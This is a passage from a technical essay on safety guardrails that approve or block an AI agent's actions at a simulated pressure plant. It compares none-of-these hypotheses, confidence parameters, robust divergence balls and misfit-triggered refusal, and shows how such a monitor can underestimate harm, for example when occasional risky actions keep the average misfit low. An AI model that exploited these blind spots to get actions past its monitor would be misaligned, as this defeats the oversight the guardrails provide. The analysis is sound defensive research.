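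Gelman and Shalizi cite this result when they object to treating "none of the above" as a small technical addition. They argue that adding it would substantially change the posterior even if somebody could calculate its likelihood. A guardrail is meant to have that effect, but the objection still matters because two equally reasonable vague assumptions can change the posterior by very different amounts. Suppose the designer had assumed that all rates up to 10% are equally likely, because no sensor at this plant has ever exceeded 10%. With the same prior of 0.001, the posterior after six warnings would be about 1.5% instead of 32%, the average harm would be 0.0025, and the guardrail would allow the action.

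The problem gets worse with more kinds of data. Suppose there are nine more sensors, for which A, B and C all correctly predict a warning in 5% of hours, and each gives one warning in the 20 hours. For a hypothesis that is vague about all ten sensors, each of these nine lowers its likelihood relative to A, B and C by a factor of about eight. Its posterior falls from 32% to about four in a billion, although A, B and C explain the original sensor as badly as before. A designer could add a separate none-of-these hypothesis for each sensor, but would then have to know in advance where the surprise might come from.

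Gelman and Shalizi would rather keep the check outside the model. They compare the updating program to an agent and the statistician to its principal. The program assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, but the statistician is not certain of this and has to check the program's work by other means. By contrast, the "open-minded Bayesianism" that Wenmackers and Romeijn propose in *New theory about old evidence* (2015) requires a none-of-these hypothesis in the model, because standard Bayesianism assumes that the correct hypothesis is already under consideration. For a guardrail, the calculation seems usable as an alarm whose sensitivity the designer has chosen, but 32% is much harder to defend as the probability that A, B and C are all wrong.

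### Comparing geologists' hypotheses with random noise

Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024), working on mineral exploration, found a way to do without a believable likelihood. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* describes their program, which decides where to drill for copper. Geologists supply hypotheses about how the ore formed, and the program updates them after each borehole. KoBold Metals, where several of the team work, has used the method on a deposit in Zambia. They can't disclose that data, so the paper tests the method on simulated deposits.

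The simulated deposits are maps of ore thickness and grade. The ore is thicker inside grabens, which are blocks of rock that have sunk between faults, and richer in zones that copper-bearing fluids have altered. Four hypotheses cover the combinations of one or two grabens with one or two altered zones. In every test, the true deposit had two grabens and two altered zones.

The team then added what it calls a null hypothesis, in which thickness and grade vary at random with no spatial pattern. Everyone knows this is false, because geology isn't random, so a geologist's hypothesis that explains the boreholes even less well has failed, whatever the right explanation turns out to be. This test doesn't require anyone to state the likelihood of all the theories that geologists haven't thought of.

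In the example the paper plots, the null overtook two of the wrong hypotheses after two boreholes and the third after seven, but never overtook the correct one. The team also repeated the exercise without the correct hypothesis. In one such run without the comparison, the program had no hypothesis with a second altered zone, concluded that the deposit wasn't worth mining and missed a large profit. With the comparison, and averaged over 17 simulated deposits, the program's choice of boreholes exposed the wrong hypotheses sooner than drilling on a regular grid. Even with 36 boreholes, the grid was too coarse to show that all of them were false. When the program finds that all its hypotheses are false, it prompts the geologists to propose better ones rather than trying to repair them itself.

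A similar null hypothesis for the plant is that each hour's warning depends on the toss of a fair coin. It gives every possible sequence of 20 readings a probability of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. For a sequence with six warnings, that is 125 times the likelihood under C. If there were only one warning, the likelihood under C would be about 20,000 times higher than under the null. Comparing C with the null therefore reveals the misfit in the example, even though nobody believes the null is true.

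But the coin hypothesis catches only large misfits. If a fault caused warnings in 15% of hours instead of the 5% C predicts, C would still fit better than the coin, and more data would only increase its lead. The true rate has to exceed about 22% before the coin fits better than C in the long run. The hypothesis that treats all rates as equally likely can also catch small misfits, because it eventually overtakes C whenever the true rate is constant and differs from 5%.

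Mern and colleagues designed the null so that its overall spread of thickness and grade resembled that of the true geology, which they knew because they had simulated it. A guardrail's designer may not have such knowledge. They say that in practice the choice can be based on the values that drilling has already found. A null with the wrong range would fit badly and might take much longer to overtake a false hypothesis. The study therefore answers the objection that nobody can state the likelihood of an unknown theory, but the alarm's sensitivity still depends on the designer's choices. The null also gives no probability of harm, so the guardrail needs another way to decide what to do after the null overtakes the other hypotheses.

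Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, use random behaviour in a similar way to model a person watching an office robot. The person thinks the robot is delivering either coffee or mail. An extra hypothesis gives every possible route the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random, and it gains probability when the robot does something that neither errand explains. They point out that setting the variable β (beta) to zero in a standard formula for predicting behaviour produces the same random hypothesis. The other way to build doubt into the model uses β.

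### A variable for confidence in the predictions

The formula comes from models of people who usually, but not always, choose what is best for them. Each possible action has a value, such as how directly a step takes a walker towards the door, and β controls how strongly the prediction favours high values:

probability of an action = exp(β × its value) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × value) over all possible actions)

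When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, more of the probability goes to the best action. Suppose a walker can go straight on or take a detour whose value is one unit lower. At β = 10 the probability of the detour is about 1 in 22,000, and at β = 0.05 it is about 49%.

Researchers traditionally call β the rationality of the person. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat it as a robot's confidence in its own model. A person who walks around a puddle is perfectly rational, but looks irrational to a robot that hasn't seen the puddle. The robot starts with a belief about which value of β is right and applies Bayes' rule after each step:

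new belief in a value of β = (old belief × the probability that this value gave to the step) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all values of β)

If β can only be 10 or 0.05, one detour multiplies the odds of low confidence by about 11,000, while one direct step only about halves them, so confidence drops at once and recovers slowly. The system in the paper uses about ten values of β. Between steps, it moves its belief slightly back towards an even spread over those values, so that older observations count for less. It predicts where the person will be by averaging over β. When confidence is low, the predicted positions spread out and more of them overlap with the robot's path, so the robot keeps further away. The system rejects points on a path where the estimated probability of a collision is over 1%.

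Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter drone. They compared the adaptive β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal that was in the drone's model, all three versions performed similarly. In the second setting, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. With the adaptive β, the drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner, while with either fixed value it came closer to the person. In the third setting, people visited two goals that were in the model and then returned to the start, which the model didn't include as a goal. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

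These results are encouraging but early. The walks were recordings, so the person could not react to the drone, and a flight with a real drone near a real person was only a demonstration. The planner also judges a path by its single riskiest moment instead of adding up the risk along it. The paper acknowledges that this is optimistic and relies on frequent replanning to compensate.

### When unexplained corrections teach the robot nothing

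A robot can also use β to decide how much to learn. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that learns what people want from how they move it. The arm holds a cup, and each hypothesis gives a different set of weights to three features of a movement: how efficient it is, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far the cup stays from a laptop. The robot keeps a joint belief over 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

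Twelve people first demonstrated how to carry the cup while avoiding the laptop. The robot identified the right weights with high confidence from ten of the demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop, and when the robot used all 12 together, its most probable β fell from around 100 to around 1, though it still found the right weights. People then demonstrated how to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the robot's features. The robot's belief spread over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β, as the authors had hoped.

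In another test, people again tried to keep the cup away from themselves but started from a different position. Some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that they were trying to avoid the laptop. With all 12 demonstrations, it was less confident, because people had ignored the laptop in some of the others, but it still favored the wrong explanation.

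The robot needs a faster method for corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. It compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. If somebody wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, the two pushes are nearly equal and β is high. A push meant to turn the cup upright may also lower it a little, but it takes far more effort than lowering the cup would need, so β is low. The robot converts β into a probability that its features can explain the correction, and scales the change in its weights by that probability, so it learns nothing from the correction if the probability is zero.

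A separate group of 12 people tested this version and one with a fixed β on four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot knew about the feature people were correcting, both versions ended up about equally close to the intended movement. In the two where it didn't, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer. People also reported less unintended learning with that version, such as having to undo earlier corrections less often, but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. That makes sense, since a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

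The arm can reasonably ignore a push it can't explain, because it can carry on with its existing plan while the person pushes again. A guardrail that did the same would make a serious mistake, because the warnings its hypotheses can't explain are the ones it should take seriously. If it learned nothing from them, it would go on allowing the rise in pressure.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. When a person wants something outside the robot's hypotheses, one of the hypotheses may still explain the person's behaviour fairly well, and the robot then mistakes misspecification "for slight noise". They expect this to happen more often with richer sets of hypotheses, which are more likely to contain one that fits. Only a larger and more varied set of demonstrations would help. The method also can't distinguish missing hypotheses from a wrong formula for how people behave.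 The first limitation is a problem for guardrails that rely on an enormous set of hypotheses to include the truth, because it is harder to notice that the truth is absent from a richer set.

### From walking people to cars and crowds

Later work has extended the β method to larger models and made it faster. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies it to a neural network that predicts other drivers' actions. The network outputs a most likely action and a spread around it. Dividing the variance by β widens the spread when confidence is low, without retraining the network or examining its internals.

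In a simulation based on recorded traffic, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With the confidence variable, the self-driving car detected the possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and stopped safely. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 metres before the line, braked as hard as it could and crashed. In a second case, where a driver ran a stop sign, the car again stopped safely with the variable and crashed without it. But the authors chose both cases because the training data contained few like them, and they tuned the lowest value of β by hand until the car was safe in both without being too cautious. Two cases chosen this way can't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

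*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) addresses the possibility that a moving target may change its goal. Its method estimates a variable similar to β, which it calls an intention parameter, and also allows for a switch of goal. A version without the switch lost accuracy when the goal changed, because it could not distinguish randomness in the movement from a change of intention. This matters when β is used as an alarm, because low confidence may mean that the world is noisy, that the right hypothesis is missing, or that a different known hypothesis has just become true.

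*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to predict where people will move. Earlier systems had to go through every position a person might occupy, so the robots moved slowly and dealt with at most two people. The new system simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, each with its own goal and value of β. It makes 125 predictions a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. The paper includes a demonstration on a real robot moving among several people. Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, at least for moving bodies with a short list of possible goals. However, faster computation does not help if the list of goals is wrong in a way that still fits the movements.

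### What lower confidence does to the estimate of harm

In the plant, the hypotheses predict warnings instead of choices, but β can work in much the same way. The guardrail raises each hypothesis's probabilities of a warning and of no warning to the power β, then rescales them to add up to one. At β = 1, the prediction is unchanged. At β = 0.5, C's warning rate rises from 5% to 19%. At β = 0, the rate is 50% under every hypothesis, the same as the coin.

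Suppose the guardrail starts with equal belief in each of these three values of β, and equal belief in each of A, B and C. After six warnings in 20 hours, the probability that β is 1 falls from a third to about 0.1%. The probabilities of the hypotheses also stay closer to a third than they did under ordinary updating. C ends at 56%, B at 26% and A at 19%, whereas C reached 99.4% under ordinary updating.

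This model also has the limitation that Bobu and colleagues describe. After three warnings in 20 hours, β = 0.5 has a posterior probability of about 90%. That suggests ordinary equipment with a somewhat noisy sensor, but a fault that nobody had described would produce the same result. The more freely β can adjust, the more easily the model treats a missing explanation as noise. An operator who wants an alarm should therefore watch β rather than the fit after β has adjusted.

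The larger problem is that none of this raises the estimate of harm. After six warnings, the average harm is about 0.0009 and the highest figure among the three hypotheses is still 0.001, so the guardrail allows the action. The drone became more cautious because a collision depends directly on where the person is, so spreading out the predicted positions also raised the estimated risk. In the plant, the harm figures are separate from the warning rates, so flattening the warning rates doesn't change the harm figures.

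The guardrail could flatten the harm figures too. C's probability of harm would then be 0.03 at β = 0.5, and at β = 0 it would be 0.5 under every hypothesis, because there are two possible outcomes, harm and no harm. The average probability of harm after six warnings would be about 0.26, and the guardrail would refuse. But there is no reason to think that equipment nobody understands fails half the time, and if the list of outcomes included more kinds of harm, a flat prediction would give harm an even higher probability. The designer would have to choose the harm figure by judgement, as with a none-of-these hypothesis or a rule outside the model that widens the bound.

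## Widening the harm bound as fit gets worse

A robust approach allows for error in the harm probabilities that the existing hypotheses give, without adding a none-of-these hypothesis or a confidence variable. The guardrail's harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any probability distribution within some distance of its hypotheses, including distributions that nobody has proposed as an account of the plant. If the distance grows when the hypotheses fit badly, the harm bound grows too.

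### The worst case within a fixed distance

Control engineers and economists developed this idea, and Watson and Holmes (2015) adapt it for statisticians in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*. They consider a ball of distributions, containing every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model is at most a chosen radius, and judge each action by its highest expected loss within the ball. The worst distribution for each action comes from multiplying the model's probability for each outcome by the exponential of a constant times that outcome's loss, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The constant rises with the radius, so a wider ball moves more probability towards the bad outcomes.

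In the plant the only outcomes that matter are harm and no harm, so the worst case is a single number. Let q be the highest harm probability in the credible set, which is C's 0.001. The harm bound is the largest p for which

p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) ≤ radius

A radius of 0.01 nats gives a harm bound of about 0.8%, a radius of 0.1 gives 3.7%, and a radius of 0.324 gives 9.1%. The last radius is the divergence between the observed warning rate of 30% and C's 5%. Using it means assuming that C may be as wrong about harm as about warnings.

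The bound rises fastest at the start. The first 0.01 nats multiply it by eight, and it passes the 1% harm limit at a radius of 0.014. The guardrail can allow an action with a lower harm figure at greater misfit. If q were 0.0001, the bound would pass the limit at 0.036. This is an advantage over blocking every action at the same level of misfit, but it disappears quickly as misfit grows. At 0.324 nats, the guardrail would block any action with a harm figure above about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, including a safe shutdown.

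Watson and Holmes try the method on the timing of breast cancer screening, where, as in the plant, a rare outcome causes most of the expected loss. They use radii of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 nats, which they describe as equivalent to reassigning 2%, 5% and 10% of the probability. Even a small radius changes which screening schedule looks best, but the choice hardly matters because the schedules have similar expected losses. The guardrail's two options, however, can have very different consequences.

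### Penalising distance instead of limiting it

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, analyse a related criterion that includes distributions at any distance from the hypotheses but subtracts a penalty of λ (lambda) times the divergence. They call the hypotheses "structured models", because each has a scientific motivation, and call the other distributions a "protective belt" around them.

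Suppose harm counts as a loss of 1 and no harm as a loss of 0. For a hypothesis with harm probability q, the criterion looks for the p that maximises

p − λ × [p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) + 1/λ. The worst case therefore multiplies the odds of harm by exp(1/λ), which is the same kind of shift as in the ball. When we put this p back into the expression, the terms containing p cancel and leave

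penalised value = λ × ln(1 + q × (exp(1/λ) − 1))

The value rises with q, so when there are several hypotheses, the guardrail needs only the highest harm probability among them. If λ is very large, the value is close to q, as it would be if the hypotheses were certain. As λ approaches zero, the value approaches 1 for any q above zero.

This value does not bound the probability of harm. With λ at 0.217, the worst-case distribution gives harm a probability of 0.0908, the same as the highest probability within the ball of radius 0.324. But the criterion subtracts a penalty of 0.217 × 0.324 = 0.0703, leaving 0.0205. The true distribution could lie within the ball and still give harm a probability more than four times 0.0205.

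*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) gives the inequality that does hold: the true expected loss is at most the penalised value plus the penalty on the true distribution. If a sticking valve makes the true probability of harm 0.2, its divergence from C's figure is 0.88 nats, and the sum is 0.21. But calculating this sum requires knowing the true distribution.

The two forms are closely related. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that the worst case in a ball is the minimum, over all λ, of λ times the radius plus the penalised value. For a radius of 0.324, the minimum is 0.0703 + 0.0205 = 0.0908, at λ = 0.217. Other values of λ give higher but still valid bounds for that ball.

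The guardrail can also use the penalised value directly to make decisions. The loss from refusing is a hundredth of the loss from harm, so if the loss from refusing is certain, the guardrail can compare the penalised value with 0.01. It then refuses when λ is below about 0.275. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also prove that the criterion respects unanimity about bets, so if every hypothesis gives one action a lower probability of harm than another, the criterion never ranks the second action as safer.

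Andrews and colleagues combine the two forms by penalising distance and excluding distributions that conflict with something the decision maker trusts. If reliable records showed that the probability of harm at plants of this design had never exceeded 5%, the guardrail could exclude anything higher, and the bound would fall from 9.1% to 5%.

### A radius that follows past fit

Both forms still require someone to choose a number. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets past observations help to set it. He models an agent who repeatedly chooses an action and sees the outcome. The agent updates the probabilities of its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, calculates a penalised worst case for each hypothesis, and averages the results by posterior probability. The agent's concern about misspecification, which is 1/λ in the formula above, changes with experience:

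concern = log-likelihood ratio ÷ (c × number of observations)

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the best distribution of any kind fits the observations than the best hypothesis does. The constant c is positive. In the plant, a warning rate of 30% makes the 20 readings about 650 times as likely as C does. The logarithm of that ratio is about 6.48, and dividing by 20 gives 0.324 nats per hour, the radius of the largest ball above.

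Dividing the misfit by the number of observations prevents a trivial error from triggering an alarm just because the run is long, which can happen with a posterior predictive check. If the true warning rate is 5.5% instead of C's 5%, the average misfit settles at about 0.00026 nats. A ball of that radius raises the harm bound from 0.001 to 0.0018, so the guardrail still allows the action.

Over short runs, however, the average is mostly noise. If C is right, 26% of 20-hour runs will still have two or more warnings. Two warnings in 20 hours give an observed rate of 10%, which has a divergence from C of 0.021 nats. A ball of that radius has a harm bound of 1.3%, so the guardrail would block the action. After 100 hours, chance alone would lead it to block the action only about 3% of the time. A practical rule would have to allow for this noise at first, when the guardrail also has the least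 evidence that C is right.

### Safe when wrong and consistent when right

Lanzani asks that an agent be safe and consistent. An agent is safe if its long-run average payoff is at most slightly below what it could guarantee no matter what happens. It is consistent if its long-run average payoff is at most slightly below that of the best action whenever one of its hypotheses is close enough to the truth.

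Ordinary Bayesian learning can fail the first requirement. In one of Lanzani's examples, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out earns nothing. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, 90% and 40%. The 40% hypothesis has the smaller divergence from the truth, so the agent settles on it, bets on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average.

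Lanzani's rule can prevent this. The average misfit settles at 0.081 nats, so the concern settles at 0.081 ÷ c. Betting on tails has a negative penalised value once the concern exceeds about 0.405, so the agent eventually stops betting if c is below 0.2, but with a higher c it keeps losing money even though it has the right kind of rule.

Lanzani proves that, for a class of problems in which the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does, some c gives both properties to any chosen precision. He also shows that in some problems, any rule whose concern becomes arbitrarily large or small relative to the average log-likelihood ratio lacks at least one of these properties. He calls an agent whose concern is proportional to that average "statistically sophisticated".

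An agent is too demanding if, for example, it divides the log-likelihood ratio by the square root of the number of observations. When no hypothesis is right, its concern grows forever, however small the error. If its behaviour settles, it chooses as if the worst distribution its hypotheses do not rule out were true. A warning rate of 5.5% would eventually lead such a guardrail to treat harm as almost certain. Lanzani compares the demanding agent with people who expect small samples to match the true probabilities closely.

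A lenient agent attributes too much of the misfit to chance. Its concern vanishes even if the misfit persists, and if its behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as it would for an agent with no doubts about its hypotheses. The sophisticated agent's concern settles at the remaining divergence divided by c, so it disappears if one of the agent's hypotheses is right about the action it keeps taking.

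Lanzani's theorem gives a good reason to let concern increase with average misfit, but it doesn't provide a value of c that works in every problem, so the designer has to choose one. In the plant, with an average misfit of 0.324 nats, c = 0.1 gives a penalised value of about 0.75%, and the guardrail allows the action. With c = 0.05, the value is 7.7%, and the guardrail refuses.

A guardrail should also depart from Lanzani's rule by using the highest worst case instead of the average. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, prove that averaging the worst cases from separate balls rewards uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. For example, a single hypothesis with a harm probability of 0.1% gives a bound of 3.7% at a radius of 0.1. If the guardrail is equally undecided between harm probabilities of zero and 0.2%, the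 worst cases are zero and 4.6%, which average only 2.3%. Using the highest worst case avoids this by setting the bound at 4.6%.

Greater concern about poor fit can make the underlying mistake worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who bids for goods of unknown quality and overlooks that sellers of better goods ask for more. The buyer already bids too low, and concern makes a bid of zero more attractive because its payoff is certain. In another example, concern helps people who underestimate the tax on additional earnings, because it makes them less willing to work extra hours for an uncertain return. Concern moves the agent towards the option with the more certain result, so it helps a guardrail only if the fallback is safer than the action.

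### Cycles of caution and confidence

The sophisticated agent may never settle on one action. In Lanzani's main example, a central bank chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy, but its hypotheses omit that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. While the bank is conservative, its hypotheses fit the results well, so its concern falls and the aggressive policy starts to look attractive. When it switches, the unexplained swings in inflation raise its concern until it switches back. Lanzani proves that neither policy can last if c is small enough, and he connects this with historical cycles in monetary policy.

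If the share of time the agent spends on each action settles down, the result is what he calls a mixed robust equilibrium, in which the average misfit across the actions produces just enough concern to make the agent indifferent between them. He argues that the agent has little reason to break the cycle, because it sees almost no difference in value between its options and cannot predict exactly when it will switch.

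That argument is less reassuring for a guardrail. Suppose C is right about warnings at normal pressure, but at higher pressure a sticking valve causes warnings in 30% of hours. Every hour, the agent proposes to raise the pressure, and the guardrail sets its radius to the average misfit over all hours. Each hour at higher pressure adds 0.324 nats of misfit, but hours at normal pressure add almost none and so lower the average. If the guardrail allows the action in about one hour in 23, the average is 0.014 nats, which keeps the bound near the harm limit. If the true probability of harm is 0.2 each time the action is allowed, harm would occur about once every five days, while the guardrail's bound would stay around 1%.

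The designer can stop this cycle by measuring misfit separately for each kind of action. The misfit at higher pressure then stays around 0.324 nats, however many quiet hours pass at normal pressure, and the guardrail keeps blocking the action. However, while the action is blocked, the guardrail gathers no further evidence about higher pressure.

### The difficulty of choosing a radius

Watson and Holmes write that calibrating the divergence "remains an open problem". They discuss a suggestion from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent to choose the radius so that the available data could not reliably distinguish the worst case from the model. This makes sense if the data include the outcomes that matter. In the plant, nobody has observed harm at higher pressure, so the data cannot distinguish a harm probability of 0.001 from one of 0.9, and the method puts no limit on the radius.

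Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a comment on Watson and Holmes, object that these balls are too abstract for anyone to choose their size by intuition. This objection seems less serious for a yes-or-no harm than for the continuous decisions that worry them most. A radius of 0.01 nats is the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time, and 0.324 is the distance to one that lands heads 88% of the time. More usefully, an engineer can read the radii in the plant as multiples of C's harm figure, about 8 for 0.01 nats and 91 for 0.324. The engineer then understands what choosing a radius means, but may still have no evidence about which multiple is right.

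Their other objection is that a ball around a very confident posterior can give a false impression of robustness. If the posterior for an unknown quantity is a bell curve, a radius of 0.1 lets its average move by only about 0.45 standard deviations. As data accumulate, the standard deviation shrinks, so the worst case moves closer to the original estimate even if the model is badly wrong.

In the plant, a ball around the posterior wouldn't help at any size, because every distribution in it would only divide probability between A, B and C, and none of these gives a harm probability above 0.001. The guardrail therefore has to draw the ball around the predictions of harm instead.

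A larger ball may also take in the wrong distributions first. In *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) fit a bell curve to data in which 20% of the points are outliers. The fitted predictions are 0.38 nats from the true distribution, but only 0.18 from a pathological one with too high an average. Any ball large enough to contain the truth therefore contains the pathological distribution too, and the decision becomes too cautious. Dellaporta and colleagues replace both the ordinary posterior and the divergence with alternatives that outliers affect less. With these changes, the truth is closer than the pathological distribution. In tests on stock ordering and investment, the new method outperformed other robust methods.

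There are limits to how far the data can determine the radius. *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (2018) concludes that, for the confidence intervals it studies, the data cannot determine how large the misspecification is. It recommends showing the results for a range of sizes, or reporting the smallest size at which a finding no longer holds. For the plant, that size is 0.014 nats, where harm is ten times as likely as C predicts. An operator who knows the equipment can judge whether an error that large is plausible.

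Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, offer another way to proceed without a known limit on the error. They combine a precise estimate that may be badly biased with a noisier one that relies on weaker assumptions. The combination aims to keep the worst-case loss as close as possible, in percentage terms, to what someone who knew the limit could achieve. A guardrail could try something similar if it had a second estimate of harm, such as one based on accident records from comparable plants, but A, B, C and a warning sensor don't provide one.

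### Misfit in warnings and error about harm

A more serious problem is that the radius comes from warnings, while the bound concerns harm. The same rule can be too cautious, too optimistic or unaware of any problem, depending on what is wrong with the plant:

| Actual condition | True probability of harm | Misfit in warnings | Harm bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose connector | 0.001 | 0.324 nats | 0.091 | Blocks a safe action |
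| Sticking valve | 0.2 | 0.324 nats | 0.091 | Blocks a dangerous action, but the bound is too low |
| Corroded vessel, warnings as C predicts | 0.5 | 0 nats | 0.001 | Allows a dangerous action |

Van Oosten and Wang show that, in the long run, a worst case over the ball does not underestimate the true risk if the radius is at least the divergence between the truth and the closest hypothesis. This divergence covers everything relevant, including harm, so the part that shows up in the warnings is only a lower bound on it. If warnings and harm are independent, the sticking valve adds 0.88 nats for harm to the 0.324 for warnings, for a total of about 1.21. A ball of that radius gives a harm bound of 26%, which covers the true 20%, but the guardrail can measure only the 0.324 nats from warnings.

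Suppose the ball is applied to warnings and harm together, and C treats the two as independent. Any distribution in the ball that matches the observed warning rate of 30% is already 0.324 nats from C because of the warnings alone, so its harm probability is still 0.001. The distribution behind the 9.1% bound keeps C's warning rate of 5%, which the readings contradict. The bound therefore rests on a separate assumption, that a hypothesis can be as wrong about harm as about warnings, and is not the worst case that fits the readings.

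That assumption also depends on the unit of time. Suppose the same sensor reported every minute, and each reading carried a sixtieth of the hourly misfit. A designer who used the average misfit per reading would get a radius of 0.0054 nats and a harm bound of about 0.6%. The guardrail would then allow an action that it would not allow with hourly readings, even though the evidence is the same.

Watson and Holmes recommend defining the ball only on quantities that affect the loss, which is another reason to measure strain in the vessel wall. Test runs with known faults could also show how errors about warnings and errors about harm tend to occur together, though this evidence would come only from faults that somebody had thought to test.

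### When every hypothesis rules out harm

The ball can turn a tiny harm probability into a much larger bound, provided the probability isn't zero. At a radius of 0.324, a probability of one in a billion becomes a bound of about 2%. If every hypothesis gives harm a probability of exactly zero, any distribution in which harm is possible is infinitely far away, so no finite radius includes it and the bound stays at zero. The penalised value is also zero for every positive λ, because q is zero in its formula.

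This could easily happen in practice. A hypothesis might include an interlock that always prevents a rupture, or a computer might round a tiny probability down to zero. Lanzani's theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the hypotheses do not rule out anything that can happen. A guardrail can't assume this about harm, and the misfit in its warnings might never reveal the mistake.

The designer could instead use maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that Dellaporta and colleagues use, which does not exclude outcomes to which the model gives zero probability. For a yes-or-no harm, this distance is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, so the worst case adds a margin to q. A margin of one percentage point would block the action even if q were zero, but the designer would have chosen that margin directly.

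Watson and Holmes also describe an older alternative, a contamination neighbourhood, which mixes the model with a small share, ε (epsilon), of another distribution. If that distribution can make harm certain, the worst-case probability of harm is (1 − ε) × q + ε. With q at zero, the guardrail would block the action once ε exceeded 1%. This is the same calculation as giving a none-of-these hypothesis a probability of ε and assuming that harm is certain if that hypothesis is true.

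## Refusing when misfit passes a threshold

Every way of widening the bound still starts from C's harm figure, however badly C fits. A hard threshold lets the guardrail discard that figure. The guardrail calculates a misfit signal alongside the harm bound and uses the bound as usual while the signal is low. Once the signal passes a fixed level, the guardrail ignores the bound, refuses the action and lets the fallback take over. In the plant, the fallback might be to hold the pressure where it is or to shut down.

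If the guardrail refuses when misfit passes a threshold, the designer doesn't have to invent a harm figure for unknown faults or choose a radius. This rule also exempts the fallback from the calculation, whereas a ball of radius 0.324 nats would block even a safe shutdown. But the designer does need a threshold, a fallback and a good reason to think refusing is the right response.

### The argument for refusing

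The simplest argument for refusing assumes that harm estimates from refuted hypotheses carry no information about harm, that the fallback is safe, and that the operator can tolerate stopping. If all three assumptions hold, using the estimate would not improve the guardrail's decision, and refusing would have little downside.

The premise about information is too strong, because C can be wrong about the sensor but still right about harm, as it is when the connector is loose. Engineers kept using Newton's theory to build bridges long after Mercury's orbit had counted against it. C's figure of 0.001 may still be correct, but that is no longer guaranteed.

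The guardrail can justify refusing without assuming that C's figure is worthless. Suppose that the cause is either a loose connector (harm probability 0.001) or a sticking valve (0.2). The average probability of harm passes the limit of 0.01 once the valve has a probability above about 4.5%, or 1 in 22, so a modest suspicion of the valve is enough. With lower stakes, the suspicion would have to be stronger. If the harm were rated at 10 units instead of 100, the valve would need a probability of about 50%.

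The longer an alarm lasts, the more refusing can cost. Each hour of refusal wastes 0.9 units on average if the connector is loose (one unit of lost production, less 0.1 of expected harm avoided) and saves 19 if the valve is sticking. After 100 hours with a loose connector, the refusals have cost almost as much as the accident they were meant to prevent. A long alarm is therefore a reason to find the cause, but it is not by itself a reason to allow the action, because the break-even probability stays the same from hour to hour. If there is a 10% probability that the valve is sticking, an inspection that identifies the cause saves about 0.8 units an hour on average, so an inspection that costs 20 units recovers its cost in about a day.

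### A threshold that the guardrail can check every hour

The posterior predictive check from earlier gives six or more warnings in 20 hours a probability of 0.0003 under C. A year contains about 438 separate periods of 20 hours, so if C is true and the guardrail uses six warnings as its threshold for refusing, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13% in a year and 76% in ten. A guardrail that instead tests all the data so far every hour, with the same cut-off each time, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

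A likelihood ratio avoids this. The designer picks a vague reference, such as the none-of-these hypothesis that makes every warning rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Every hour, the guardrail takes the likelihood of all the readings so far under the reference and divides it by their likelihood under each of A, B and C. It raises the alarm only if all three ratios are at least 1/δ, where δ is now the chance of a false alarm the designer will tolerate.

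The proof uses Ville's result again. If C is true, the ratio of the reference to C starts at 1 and does not rise on average, for the same reason as W in the proof of the harm bound, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The alarm goes off only if this ratio reaches 1/δ for every hypothesis, including the true one, so the chance of a false alarm is also at most δ. This holds for any number of hypotheses and any priors, over a run of any length.

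After six warnings in 20 hours, the ratio against C is about 161, and the ratios against A and B are far higher. The alarm sounds at δ = 0.01, which requires a ratio of 100, but not at δ = 0.001, which requires 1,000. A seventh warning in the same 20 hours would have raised the ratio against C to about 1,500.

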